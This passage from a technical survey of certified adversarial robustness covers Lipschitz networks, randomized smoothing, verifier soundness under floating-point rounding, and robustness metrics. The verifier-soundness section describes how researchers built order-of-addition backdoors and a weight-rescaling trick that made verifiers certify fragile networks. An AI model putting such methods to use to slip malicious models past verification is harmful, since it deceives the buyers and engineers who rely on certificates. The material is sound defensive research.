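Increasing the size of Lipschitz networks can improve both certified and clean accuracy. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, increasing its parameters from 64 million to a billion. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve certified accuracy further. Despite its size, LipNeXt has only half a point more certified accuracy than the earlier BRONet with generated images at a radius of 36/255 on the full ImageNet.

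Most recent progress has been at small ℓ∞ radii, and progress at large radii has almost stopped. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues reached 35.4% certified accuracy with plain IBP, a method from 2018, and 35.3% with MTL-IBP, from 2024. Clean accuracy was about three percentage points higher with MTL-IBP.

### Generated training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and larger networks start to overfit them. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without adding data, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Researchers therefore add images generated by diffusion models.

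With 4 million generated images, BRONet's certified accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.3% at 36/255 and from 42.5% to 54.5% at 108/255. Clean accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.2%. On ImageNet, 2 million generated images added about 3 points to both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255.

Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. BRONet gained less per doubling from generated images. At Prach and Lampert's rate, going from 50,000 images to just over 4 million, or 6.3 doublings, would have added about 32 points, but the actual gains were 8 to 12 points. Generated images may contain less new information than real ones, though the networks and training methods also differ between the studies.

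Even if each doubling of the training images brings a steady gain, the number of images needed soon becomes very large. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack. Their scaling law predicts a plateau at around 90%, but reaching it would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

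Transformers, the networks used in language models and many image classifiers, contain attention layers. An attention layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products of the tokens, so the input determines both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

For example, suppose there are two tokens, the numbers s and t, and no learned matrices. The first token's new value is an average of s and t, with weights proportional to exp(s·s) and exp(s·t). At s = 0 both weights are one half, so the new value is t/2. Its rate of change with respect to s at that point is 0.5 + t²/4, which is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no single constant L bounds the rate for all inputs.

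Pixel values are limited, so the rate is finite for actual images, but the bound on it can be very large and multiplies from layer to layer. Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which divides a token's values by their spread, so it can greatly amplify small differences when the spread is close to zero.

Researchers have designed attention layers that avoid the dot product. One version computes the weights from the squared distance between tokens, but its Lipschitz bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Another rescales the tokens to a fixed length before comparing them. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and these modified layers are more useful for keeping training stable than for certification. LipNeXt borrows the general layout of transformers but uses shifts instead of attention.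 Getting a Lipschitz certificate today therefore requires giving up ordinary attention, which rules out most existing large models.

### Does the method or the target cost accuracy?

Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable for any robust classifier, and some may come from requiring a proof that takes little computation. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

Leino and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz requirement need not reduce robust accuracy on a given finite set of images. If a classifier is robust at radius ε on every image in the set, images with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, as the second section explained. One can then build a classifier that gives every point in the input space the label of the nearest image in the set and uses the distance to the closest boundary between labels as its score. A distance never changes faster than the input moves,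 so this score has L = 1. Each image is more than ε from a boundary, so its certificate covers the whole ball. Photographs easily meet the separation requirement at small radii. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.01 in every value are 0.55 apart in the ℓ2 norm, while a radius of 36/255 requires a separation of 0.28.

But the construction relies on knowing the labels. For a new image, it copies the label of the nearest labeled image, which works poorly for photographs. It shows that robust and accurate classifiers exist for a finite set of images, but not that a network can learn one that also works on new images.

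Lai and colleagues attribute the problem to the Lipschitz constraint itself. They argue that a small L limits the variety of functions a network can represent, and support this with an inequality: a network's average margin loss on the training images is at least its error rate on new images, minus a term that grows with this variety. With little variety, the training loss cannot be much lower than the error rate on new images. This limits overfitting but does not show that Lipschitz networks must be inaccurate, since a network with a 5% error rate on new images and a training loss of 5% would satisfy the inequality.

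Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, a loss that rewarded larger margins on every image raised the median certified radius only from 0.258 to 0.275, while the variance of the radii grew by more than a third. The network mainly widened margins that were already large. Yet LipNeXt's overfitting suggests that on CIFAR-10 the network was limited more by a shortage of data than by a lack of flexibility. Theory also partly supports the view that Lipschitz networks are flexible enough. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that certain networks with L = 1 can approximate any function with L = 1 as closely as desired, but the proofs cover only functions with a single output.

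For small ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10, most of the accuracy loss seems to come from the methods and the data. BRONet without generated images is 13 points less accurate than the ordinary network, while the largest LipNeXt with generated images is only 2 points less accurate. The radius is 36/255 in both cases, so it cannot explain the 11-point difference.

Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is a useful comparison because it has nearly the same target but does not need to make proofs easy. The PGD-trained network of Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 83.8%, 11 points below the ordinary network. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is another 30 points lower. This 30-point gap is probably due more to the demand for provability than to robustness itself, though the networks also differ in design. The 11-point drop may come from robustness itself or be another effect of limited data.

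## Randomized smoothing, which certifies any classifier

Randomized smoothing works with any network, whereas certified training and Lipschitz layers restrict the network to make proofs easier to compute. The smoothed classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a radius around the input within which an attacker cannot change this vote. Earlier proofs by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues had given smaller radii for the same classifier.

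### The vote and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the label that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr_{ε∼N(0, σ²I)}( f(x + ε) = c ).

If the winning label has a probability p above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

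can alter g's label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99, so with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the radius is 1.16.

For the linear classifier from the first section, the formula gives the exact radius. The score difference 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 equals 2 at (1, 1), where the exact ℓ2 radius is 0.4. Noise with σ = 0.5 adds a normal variable with standard deviation 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the score difference. The label stays A unless the difference falls by more than 2, so p = Φ(2/2.5) = Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. The formula then gives R = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for every two-class linear classifier and that smoothing leaves the classifier's labels unchanged.

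### Why the vote changes slowly

Suppose there are two classes, and we know only that f returns A for a share p of the noisy copies of x. When an attacker moves x by δ, the noisy copies shift by δ too. The old and new distributions overlap, so f still returns A for many of the new copies.

A loses the most votes if f returns A at the points that the move makes rarer and B at the points that it makes more common. Points further along δ become more common, so the worst possible f divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and returns B beyond it. If A has a share p of the votes at x, this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. A loses its majority only when the centre of the cloud crosses the boundary. In the example with R = 1.16, a change of length 0.5 leaves A with at least Φ(2.33 − 1), or 91%, of the votes.

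Since this worst-case f is a possible classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, even though the smoothed version of a particular network may be robust much further out.

The proof does not refer to layers, weights or gradients. The base classifier can be a network with a billion parameters, a decision tree or an online service that returns only labels. Its size affects how long each run takes, but not whether the certificate is valid.

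### Estimating the probability from samples

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

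If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the lower bound is 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.145 instead of 1.16. If all 100,000 agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. This cap rises slowly with the number of samples, from 3.2σ for 10,000 to 4.3σ for a million, so certifying a large radius requires a large σ.

But strong noise makes images hard to classify. At σ = 0.25, the noise on an ImageNet picture has an ℓ2 length of about 97, almost 200 times a certified radius of 0.5. Ordinary networks are trained without such noise, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training images. With a ResNet-50, they certified 49% of 500 sampled ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images.

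Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds, because 100 noisy copies were enough for most images. The program abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

A certificate for g guarantees almost nothing about f, so it does not protect a company that deploys f. Suppose f labels everything near x correctly except for a tiny spot at a distance of 0.01. Random noise hardly ever hits the spot, so p is close to 1 and g can have a radius of 1 or more, while f has a radius below 0.01.

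Smoothing can also introduce errors. If x lies in a narrow strip that f correctly labels A, and f returns B on both sides, most noisy copies of x fall outside the strip, so g returns B. The method may then certify this wrong label.

The program that runs in practice also differs from g because it sees only a sample of the votes. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change the winner but can make its majority very small. In the example with R = 1.16, a change of length 1.1 may leave the winner with only 55% of the votes, and a program that draws 100 copies will usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. Guaranteeing the winner 60% of the votes, for example, means subtracting 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.6), about 0.13, from the radius.

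### Putting a denoiser in front

In 2020, Salman and colleagues avoided retraining the classifier by adding a denoiser that removes the noise before classification. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form f. They certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 with denoisers they trained themselves.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model instead. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing Gaussian noise from training pictures. A training picture x with noise added has the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise, where α falls from step to step. To handle noise of size σ, the method picks the step at which σ² = (1 − α)/α and multiplies the noisy picture by √α. On the model's pixel scale, σ = 0.5 corresponds to α = 0.8.

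Generating a picture usually takes hundreds of denoising steps, but Carlini and colleagues run the model only once per noisy copy. This is faster, and ordinary classifiers were also more accurate on the resulting pictures. The suggested explanation is that each further step adds new noise, so it can only destroy information about the original picture.

"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier, 857 million parameters in total, and trained neither further. At radius 0.5, the combined model certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At radius 3, it certified only 13.1%, while an earlier method reached 23.4%.

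The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The third row comes from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), in which a second network chooses σ for each image.

| Base classifier | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser and ordinary classifier (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
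| Diffusion denoiser, σ chosen per image (2025) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The first two rows use the best σ for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. A larger σ can certify larger radii but lowers accuracy. In tests by Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples, σ = 0.25 gave 86.6% accuracy without an attack but no certificates at radius 1. With σ = 1, they certified 19.3% of images at that radius, but accuracy without an attack fell to 48.0%.

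Choosing σ separately for each image is risky because an attacker might change the choice. Sun and colleagues smooth the choice as well. One smoothed network selects σ and has a radius within which its selection cannot change. The classifier then votes under the selected noise and gets its own radius. The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system, and the error probabilities of the two steps add up.

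On CIFAR-10, this method certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for an earlier method that also adapts σ. The benefit is less clear on ImageNet, where, according to the paper's figures, a fixed σ of 0.5 with an unmodified classifier does better at every radius up to 1.5 (64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%). With that σ, 10,000 samples cannot produce a certificate at radius 2.

Other work tries to improve the pipeline. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second round of smoothing around each denoised image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the diffusion model misestimates the added noise, and trains the classifier to withstand the resulting distortions. It reports new best results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) says that smoothing can still certify only against small perturbations and lowers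 accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### The obstacle of many pixels

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls, but many benchmarks use ℓ∞ balls. If all d pixel values change by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d. To cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of about 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. With p = 0.99, these radii require σ values of 0.75 and 5.2, on pixels that range from 0 to 1.

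Sun and colleagues certify 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75. MTL-IBP, the certified training method from the previous section, reaches 35.3% at the corresponding ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. But smoothing does well at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certify 65.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 after fine-tuning their classifier, about the same as the best certified training. Their clean accuracy is higher, at 91.2% compared with 80% to 84%. However, their classifier learned from millions of additional images, so these results don't isolate the effect of the method.

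In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied whether another kind of noise could do better if it is drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel. Their proof uses a base classifier that compares the sum of all pixel values with a threshold. Random noise typically moves this sum by σ√d, because most of it cancels. An attacker who raises every pixel by ε moves it by εd, so the vote can flip once ε is a modest multiple of σ/√d. For a given p and σ, the certified ℓ∞ radius must therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, whereas for noise drawn uniformly from an interval the radius shrinks like 1/d.

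Their theorem does not cover noise that is correlated between pixels. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that if any noise distribution, correlated or not, protects every base classifier within a fixed ℓ∞ radius, its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixels. Smoothing can therefore do little better for ℓ∞ than certify an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and divide it by √d.

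*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to noise whose distribution depends on the input. The result assumes that a label with a clear majority keeps its majority within the radius, and that the noise does not make distant inputs indistinguishable. The ℓ∞ radius is then at most of order 1/√d, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii cannot grow with d.

These theorems rule out large certificates that use only the vote probability and hold for every base classifier. They do not show that a particular smoothed classifier is fragile, and they do not apply to verifiers that inspect the network. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that gathers more information about the base classifier, but it is 100 times slower. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites evidence that measuring how the vote changes near the input yields a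 larger radius. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reviewed such efforts and found much theory about the obstacle but little work on overcoming it.

The theorem of Yang and colleagues also relies on a condition on distant inputs that is stronger than their description of it as very mild suggests. Under ℓ∞, the condition applies even to two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other. The noise must not hide that pixel, although a classifier of photographs could do without it. Cohen and colleagues point out that images with higher resolution tolerate more noise. For example, averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 picture produces a 56-by-56 picture with a quarter of the noise. If the smaller picture is still recognisable, the larger one can tolerate four times the σ with 16 times as many pixels. Because σ then grows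 as √d, the ℓ∞ radius need not shrink merely because the resolution increases, though it does not grow either.

### Hiding or replacing words

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that smoothing requires neither Gaussian noise nor continuous inputs. For a text classifier, the noise can be random masking of words. Suppose a message has 50 words, and each noisy copy shows five randomly chosen words and masks the other 45. If an attacker replaces r words, the copies that show none of them are unchanged, so only the votes from the other copies can change.

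One replaced word appears in 10% of the copies. With five replaced words, 42% of the copies contain at least one. A label with at least 95% of the votes therefore keeps at least 53% after any five replacements. Six replacements could affect 49% of the copies and leave the label without a majority, so the certificate covers at most five. With 80% of the votes, it covers at most three. However, the base classifier must recognise the topic or tone of a message from five words out of 50. Showing more words makes this easier but lets each replacement affect more votes.

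The radius here is a number of replaced words. It covers any replacement, including nonsense, but not an inserted word that shifts all later words by one position. It also doesn't depend on whether a replacement changes the meaning. If a classifier has a certified radius of one word at "The drug is now safe", it provably gives "The drug is not safe" the same label, so it is wrong about one of them whenever their correct labels differ.

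Alternatively, each noisy copy can replace every word with a random entry from that word's list of synonyms. Suppose each list has ten entries, and an attacker may only swap a word for one whose list shares nine of them. One can then pair the random choices from the two lists so that they match 90% of the time. One swap therefore changes at most 10% of the votes, and five change at most 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so a label with more than 91% of the votes is safe against five swaps. This radius reflects changes in meaning better, but only if the lists contain true synonyms, and the certificate does not cover words outside them.

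### What smoothing costs

Smoothing largely removes network size as an obstacle to certification. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 has a certified accuracy of 37% on ImageNet, and the version with a diffusion model has 54.3%. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network reaches 22.4% with a deterministic certificate. Part of the difference arises because the deterministic certificate requires a Lipschitz bound, which constrains every layer.

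Randomized smoothing moves the computation from building or analysing the network to running it many times per image, whereas a Lipschitz network produces its certificate in a single run. Carlini and colleagues process 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, so 100,000 noisy copies of one image take about two minutes. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 test images would take two weeks on one graphics processor. Sun and colleagues use 10,000 copies and need 14.1 seconds per image with a fixed σ, or 22.6 seconds when the system also selects σ.

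An operator can reduce this computation by certifying only a test set and classifying about 100 noisy copies of each new input, which then gets a label but no radius. Even 100 runs per picture may be too many for a camera in a moving car.

The certificates also have a small chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt, consider even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% unacceptable where security is critical, and say that reducing it takes many more samples. But the increase is moderate. If all 100,000 votes agree, lowering the permitted error from one in 1,000 to one in a billion reduces the maximum radius from 3.8σ to 3.5σ, and tripling the samples restores it. A rate of one in 1,000 is more worrying if an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly, because each attempt uses new noise and is another chance to get a false certificate.

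The guarantee applies to a different classifier, and whether that matters depends on the task. A provider that can choose what to deploy can use g and accept its lower accuracy. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used scores 88.6% on ImageNet by itself and 82.8% in the smoothed system with the least noise. An engineer who must approve an existing network cannot replace it with g. For the ACAS Xu networks, smoothing would replace the advice under review with a vote among the network's outputs for randomly altered distances and speeds.

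## Whether a proof holds for the program that runs

An engineer who approves an existing network needs a guarantee about the program that will run. Verifiers and certificates rely on theorems about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the program rounds nearly every result. The rounding depends on the hardware and the order of the calculations. Verifiers are also programs, so they can have bugs.

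### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits and an exponent. Double precision keeps about 16 decimal digits, and single precision, which most neural networks use, keeps about seven. Because results are rounded, the order of addition can change a sum. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If this sum is the score of class A and class B scores 0.6, A wins by about 10^−16 in the first order but ties with B in the second. A program that settles ties in favour of the class listed first may then return B.

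The difference can be much larger if big numbers cancel. Single precision cannot represent 16,777,217, or 2^24 + 1, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. So 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 0 if calculated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. If a network then subtracts 0.5 to get its score difference, the result is −0.5 or 0.5, and the label depends on the order of calculation.

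A neuron in an image network often adds hundreds or thousands of products. A graphics processor divides this work among parallel units, and the order of addition can vary with the processor, software library and batch size, or even between runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier makes no false claims about the real-number network, from practical soundness, where it makes no false claims about any output the deployed program can produce.

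### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding errors make some verifiers unsound in ways an attacker can exploit. For a trained network, they searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

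Some verifiers turn the robustness question into an optimisation problem, with a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron that could be either off or on, and pass it to a general-purpose solver, which also rounds. Zombori and colleagues (2021) attacked this kind of verifier with a network built to exploit the solver's rounding. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it succeeded against three verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly). DeepPoly and DeepZ, which only propagate bounds, detected the problem.

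Szász and colleagues then showed that a proof can be correct for the real-number network and false for the deployed one. They added a "detector" neuron to an MNIST classifier. In one version, the neuron adds 512 ones, adds a large number such as 16,777,216, and then subtracts that number. In this order every step is exact and the result is 512. If the large number comes first, each added 1 is rounded away and the result is 0. The classifier works normally when the result is 512 and gives wrong labels when it is 0. With real numbers the result is always 512, so the wrong labels never appear.

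Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers. All ten missed this backdoor and another triggered by a change of precision. Six missed an easier order-dependent backdoor, and all ten detected the easiest backdoor, in which the network misbehaves even in real-number arithmetic.

Some of the backdoors activated on ordinary systems. When the software library PyTorch ran the network with the most easily activated backdoor on a graphics processor, the network classified 0.11% of test images correctly if it processed them one at a time, but 98.11% if it processed ten at a time. With another library, Flux, on an ordinary processor, the pattern was reversed. The backdoor with 512 ones never activated in the eight environments tested, so there is less evidence that it is dangerous in practice. Training is unlikely to produce such weights by accident, so the experiments mainly concern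 networks from a malicious supplier.

### A false certificate for 98% of images

A bug can invalidate certificates even without rounding error. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines the published code for the abstaining classifier of Leino and colleagues. The code certifies outputs using their margins and a Lipschitz bound, which it calculates from an estimated amplification factor for each layer.

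Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel, so they do not make the network more robust. The certification code nevertheless reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

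The cause was a small constant in a method called power iteration, which estimates the largest amplification factor of a layer with weight matrix M:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Multiply v by MᵀM, which turns it towards the direction that M stretches most.
3. Divide v by its length, so that its length is 1 again, and return to step 2.
4. After enough rounds, estimate the factor from how much M stretches v.

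To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10^−9 to the length in step 3. For a layer with a single weight of 10^−5, step 2 reduces the length from 1 to 10^−10. Dividing by 10^−10 would restore it to 1, but the code divides by 1.1 × 10^−9 and gets about 0.09. Repeating this error shrinks the vector further, and the code estimated the layer's factor as 9.43 × 10^−6 instead of 10^−5. The error grows as the weights get smaller, so repeated halving eventually made the Lipschitz bound far too low. The formula was wrong, so exact arithmetic would not have helped.

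Tobler and colleagues found two other flaws. The code certified any input that gave all classes equal scores, at every radius, even though such an input lies exactly on a boundary between labels. An attacker who knows the weights can find these inputs by gradient descent. The second flaw, unlike the first, came from rounding. When the weights were about 10^−38, the code calculated a Lipschitz bound of 0 and certified every input.

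Even a correct version of power iteration is unsuitable for proofs because it approaches the factor from below, and a Lipschitz bound that is too low gives a radius that is too large. Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so that its factor is 2. Starting in the direction (1, 1), the estimates are 1.58, then 1.96, and they get closer to 2 without exceeding it.

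### How often verifiers are wrong

Manino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to expose floating-point errors in verifiers. Le and Cao (2026) report in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that 3% of the verifiers' verdicts on it were wrong. The rate on ordinary problems is probably lower, since the benchmark targets such errors.

A false proof usually goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench makes false proofs detectable by planting counterexamples that PGD and similar attacks rarely find. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues ran it with 50 instances, all of which had counterexamples, so any reported proof was false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, however, so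 an independent test would be stronger evidence of that tool's soundness.

For the first time, the organisers also found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. For example, a wrong label might lead by 3 × 10^−7 on the tool's graphics processor but trail by 2 × 10^−7 on the organisers' machine. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. The exact check required a violation on the evaluation machine, while the tolerant check also accepted inputs that missed a violation by up to 10^−6. The table gives the number of incorrect results in the regular track, including missing counterexamples.

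| Tool | Exact check | Tolerance of 10^−6 | Benchmark behind the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | Sentence classifiers |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

The numbers under the exact check are too low. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, the organisers credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 instances counted as both proved and refuted. They also gave NeuralSAT and CORA points for their 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench. The tolerant check may be slightly too harsh, because an input that narrowly misses a violation may not be a counterexample.

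Most of the errors come from tools that do not guarantee a proof. SobolBox samples inputs, and its developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV's errors probably come from its probabilistic conformal mode. The other five tools gave nine wrong answers out of about 10,500, excluding results on SoundnessBench. The true number may be higher, because a false proof counts as an error only if another tool finds a counterexample.

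### Making the proof match the arithmetic

Verifiers usually protect against rounding errors with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the detector with 512 ones, suppose the verifier starts with the large number. After it adds the first 1, the bounds are 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. Each further 1 raises the upper bound by 2, and after the final subtraction the interval runs from 0 to 1,024, which includes both possible results, 0 and 512. But if the verifier adds the ones first, every step is exact, and its interval contains only 512.

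Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds with outward rounding contain the deployed program's result if they are computed with that program's precision and order of operations. Engineers can fix the order, but this limits how the hardware can run sums in parallel. A new processor, library or batch size may also require a new proof. If the order is not fixed, using the order that gives the lowest result would produce a valid lower bound. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard, and they show that adding the largest numbers first does not always find it.

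A cruder method covers every order of addition by widening the verifier's bounds for each neuron enough to allow for the rounding error. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error in a sum of n numbers to roughly n × u × (the sum of their absolute values), where u is about 6 × 10^−8 in single precision. For the detector, this limit is about 1,000, enough to include the result 0. For a neuron that adds 3,072 products with an average absolute value of 0.01, it is about 0.006. These allowances accumulate from layer to layer and make proofs harder, and they do not cover libraries that calculate convolutions by a different formula.

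Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed unit, so additions are exact in any order unless a result gets too large to store. The rounding error in other operations has a known limit. The engineer must first convert the network to this format, which can change its accuracy.

### Checking the verifier

To rule out bugs, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets its specification. The certifier uses exact fractions and replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches each layer's amplification factor from above. For the layer with a factor of 2, the successive estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

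Formally verifying software takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, according to work cited by Tobler and colleagues. Computing the Lipschitz bounds for their own certifier took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network that was only 57.7% accurate. After that, certifying an output took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier currently handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's weighted sum).

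A complex verifier would be much harder to verify in this way, but it could output its proof for a small, trusted program to check. For the earlier two-neuron network, whose margin is 0.25 + h₁ − h₂, the proof file could list the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In both cases h₁ equals h₂, so a counterexample would require 0.25 ≤ 0.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every x and that each ends in a contradiction. It can do this with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier chose the split. But for a large network, the file may contain a huge number of cases. Kaulen and colleagues say that requiring such proofs in the competition is a long-term goal.

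A checked proof and the Dafny certifier both protect against errors in the verifier, but neither accounts for rounding errors in the deployed network. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that their specification models the network with real numbers.

### How much the errors matter

Rounding probably has little effect on published certified accuracies for ordinary trained networks. In a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, an error of 10^−6 in the margin changes the certified ℓ2 radius by about 7 × 10^−7. That is one part in 200,000 of the common radius of 36/255, so it affects only images whose certificates barely reach the required radius. Results from Tobler and colleagues also suggest a small effect, since their verified certifier certified 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points fewer images than the flawed code on their MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Some of this difference may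 come from slightly looser bounds rather than false certificates.

Bugs can have a much larger effect, and a large radius does not protect against them. The constant in power iteration did little harm on networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally for robustness, but it made a fragile network appear almost perfectly robust at 1.58. Such a bug matters most when the network comes from someone with a motive to deceive. A buyer could run attacks on the deployed system, using the same processor, library and batch size as in normal operation. Even an ordinary accuracy test on that system would expose a backdoor that reduces accuracy to 0.11%, but it could easily miss one that changes only a few labels.

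## What the reported robustness numbers measure

A correct certificate gives a radius for one input. To compare classifiers, researchers summarise results for hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the choice of summary can change which classifier ranks higher. Some published scores look like guarantees but are neither upper nor lower bounds on the true robustness.

### The usual metrics

The common metrics all describe the minimal adversarial distance r(x), which is the distance from an input x to the nearest input with a different label. For the linear classifier from the first section, r(x) is 0.4 at (1, 1) under the ℓ2 norm.

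Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy at radius ε as the probability that a classifier labels a random input correctly and keeps that label throughout the ball around it. Computing this probability exactly is rarely possible. Empirical robust accuracy, introduced in the first section, bounds it from above, and certified accuracy bounds it from below. Researchers also report other numbers:

- The accuracy-radius curve shows empirical robust accuracy or certified accuracy for every ε instead of a single one. It is an upper bound if it comes from attacks and a lower bound if it comes from proofs.
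- The minimal adversarial distance itself is exact if a complete method computes it. A distance found by an attack is only an upper bound.
- The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of the certified radii, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It is a lower bound on the mean of r(x) under the same rule.
- Estimated scores such as CLEVER approximate a lower bound on r(x) from random samples. They can be too high or too low, so they are not bounds.

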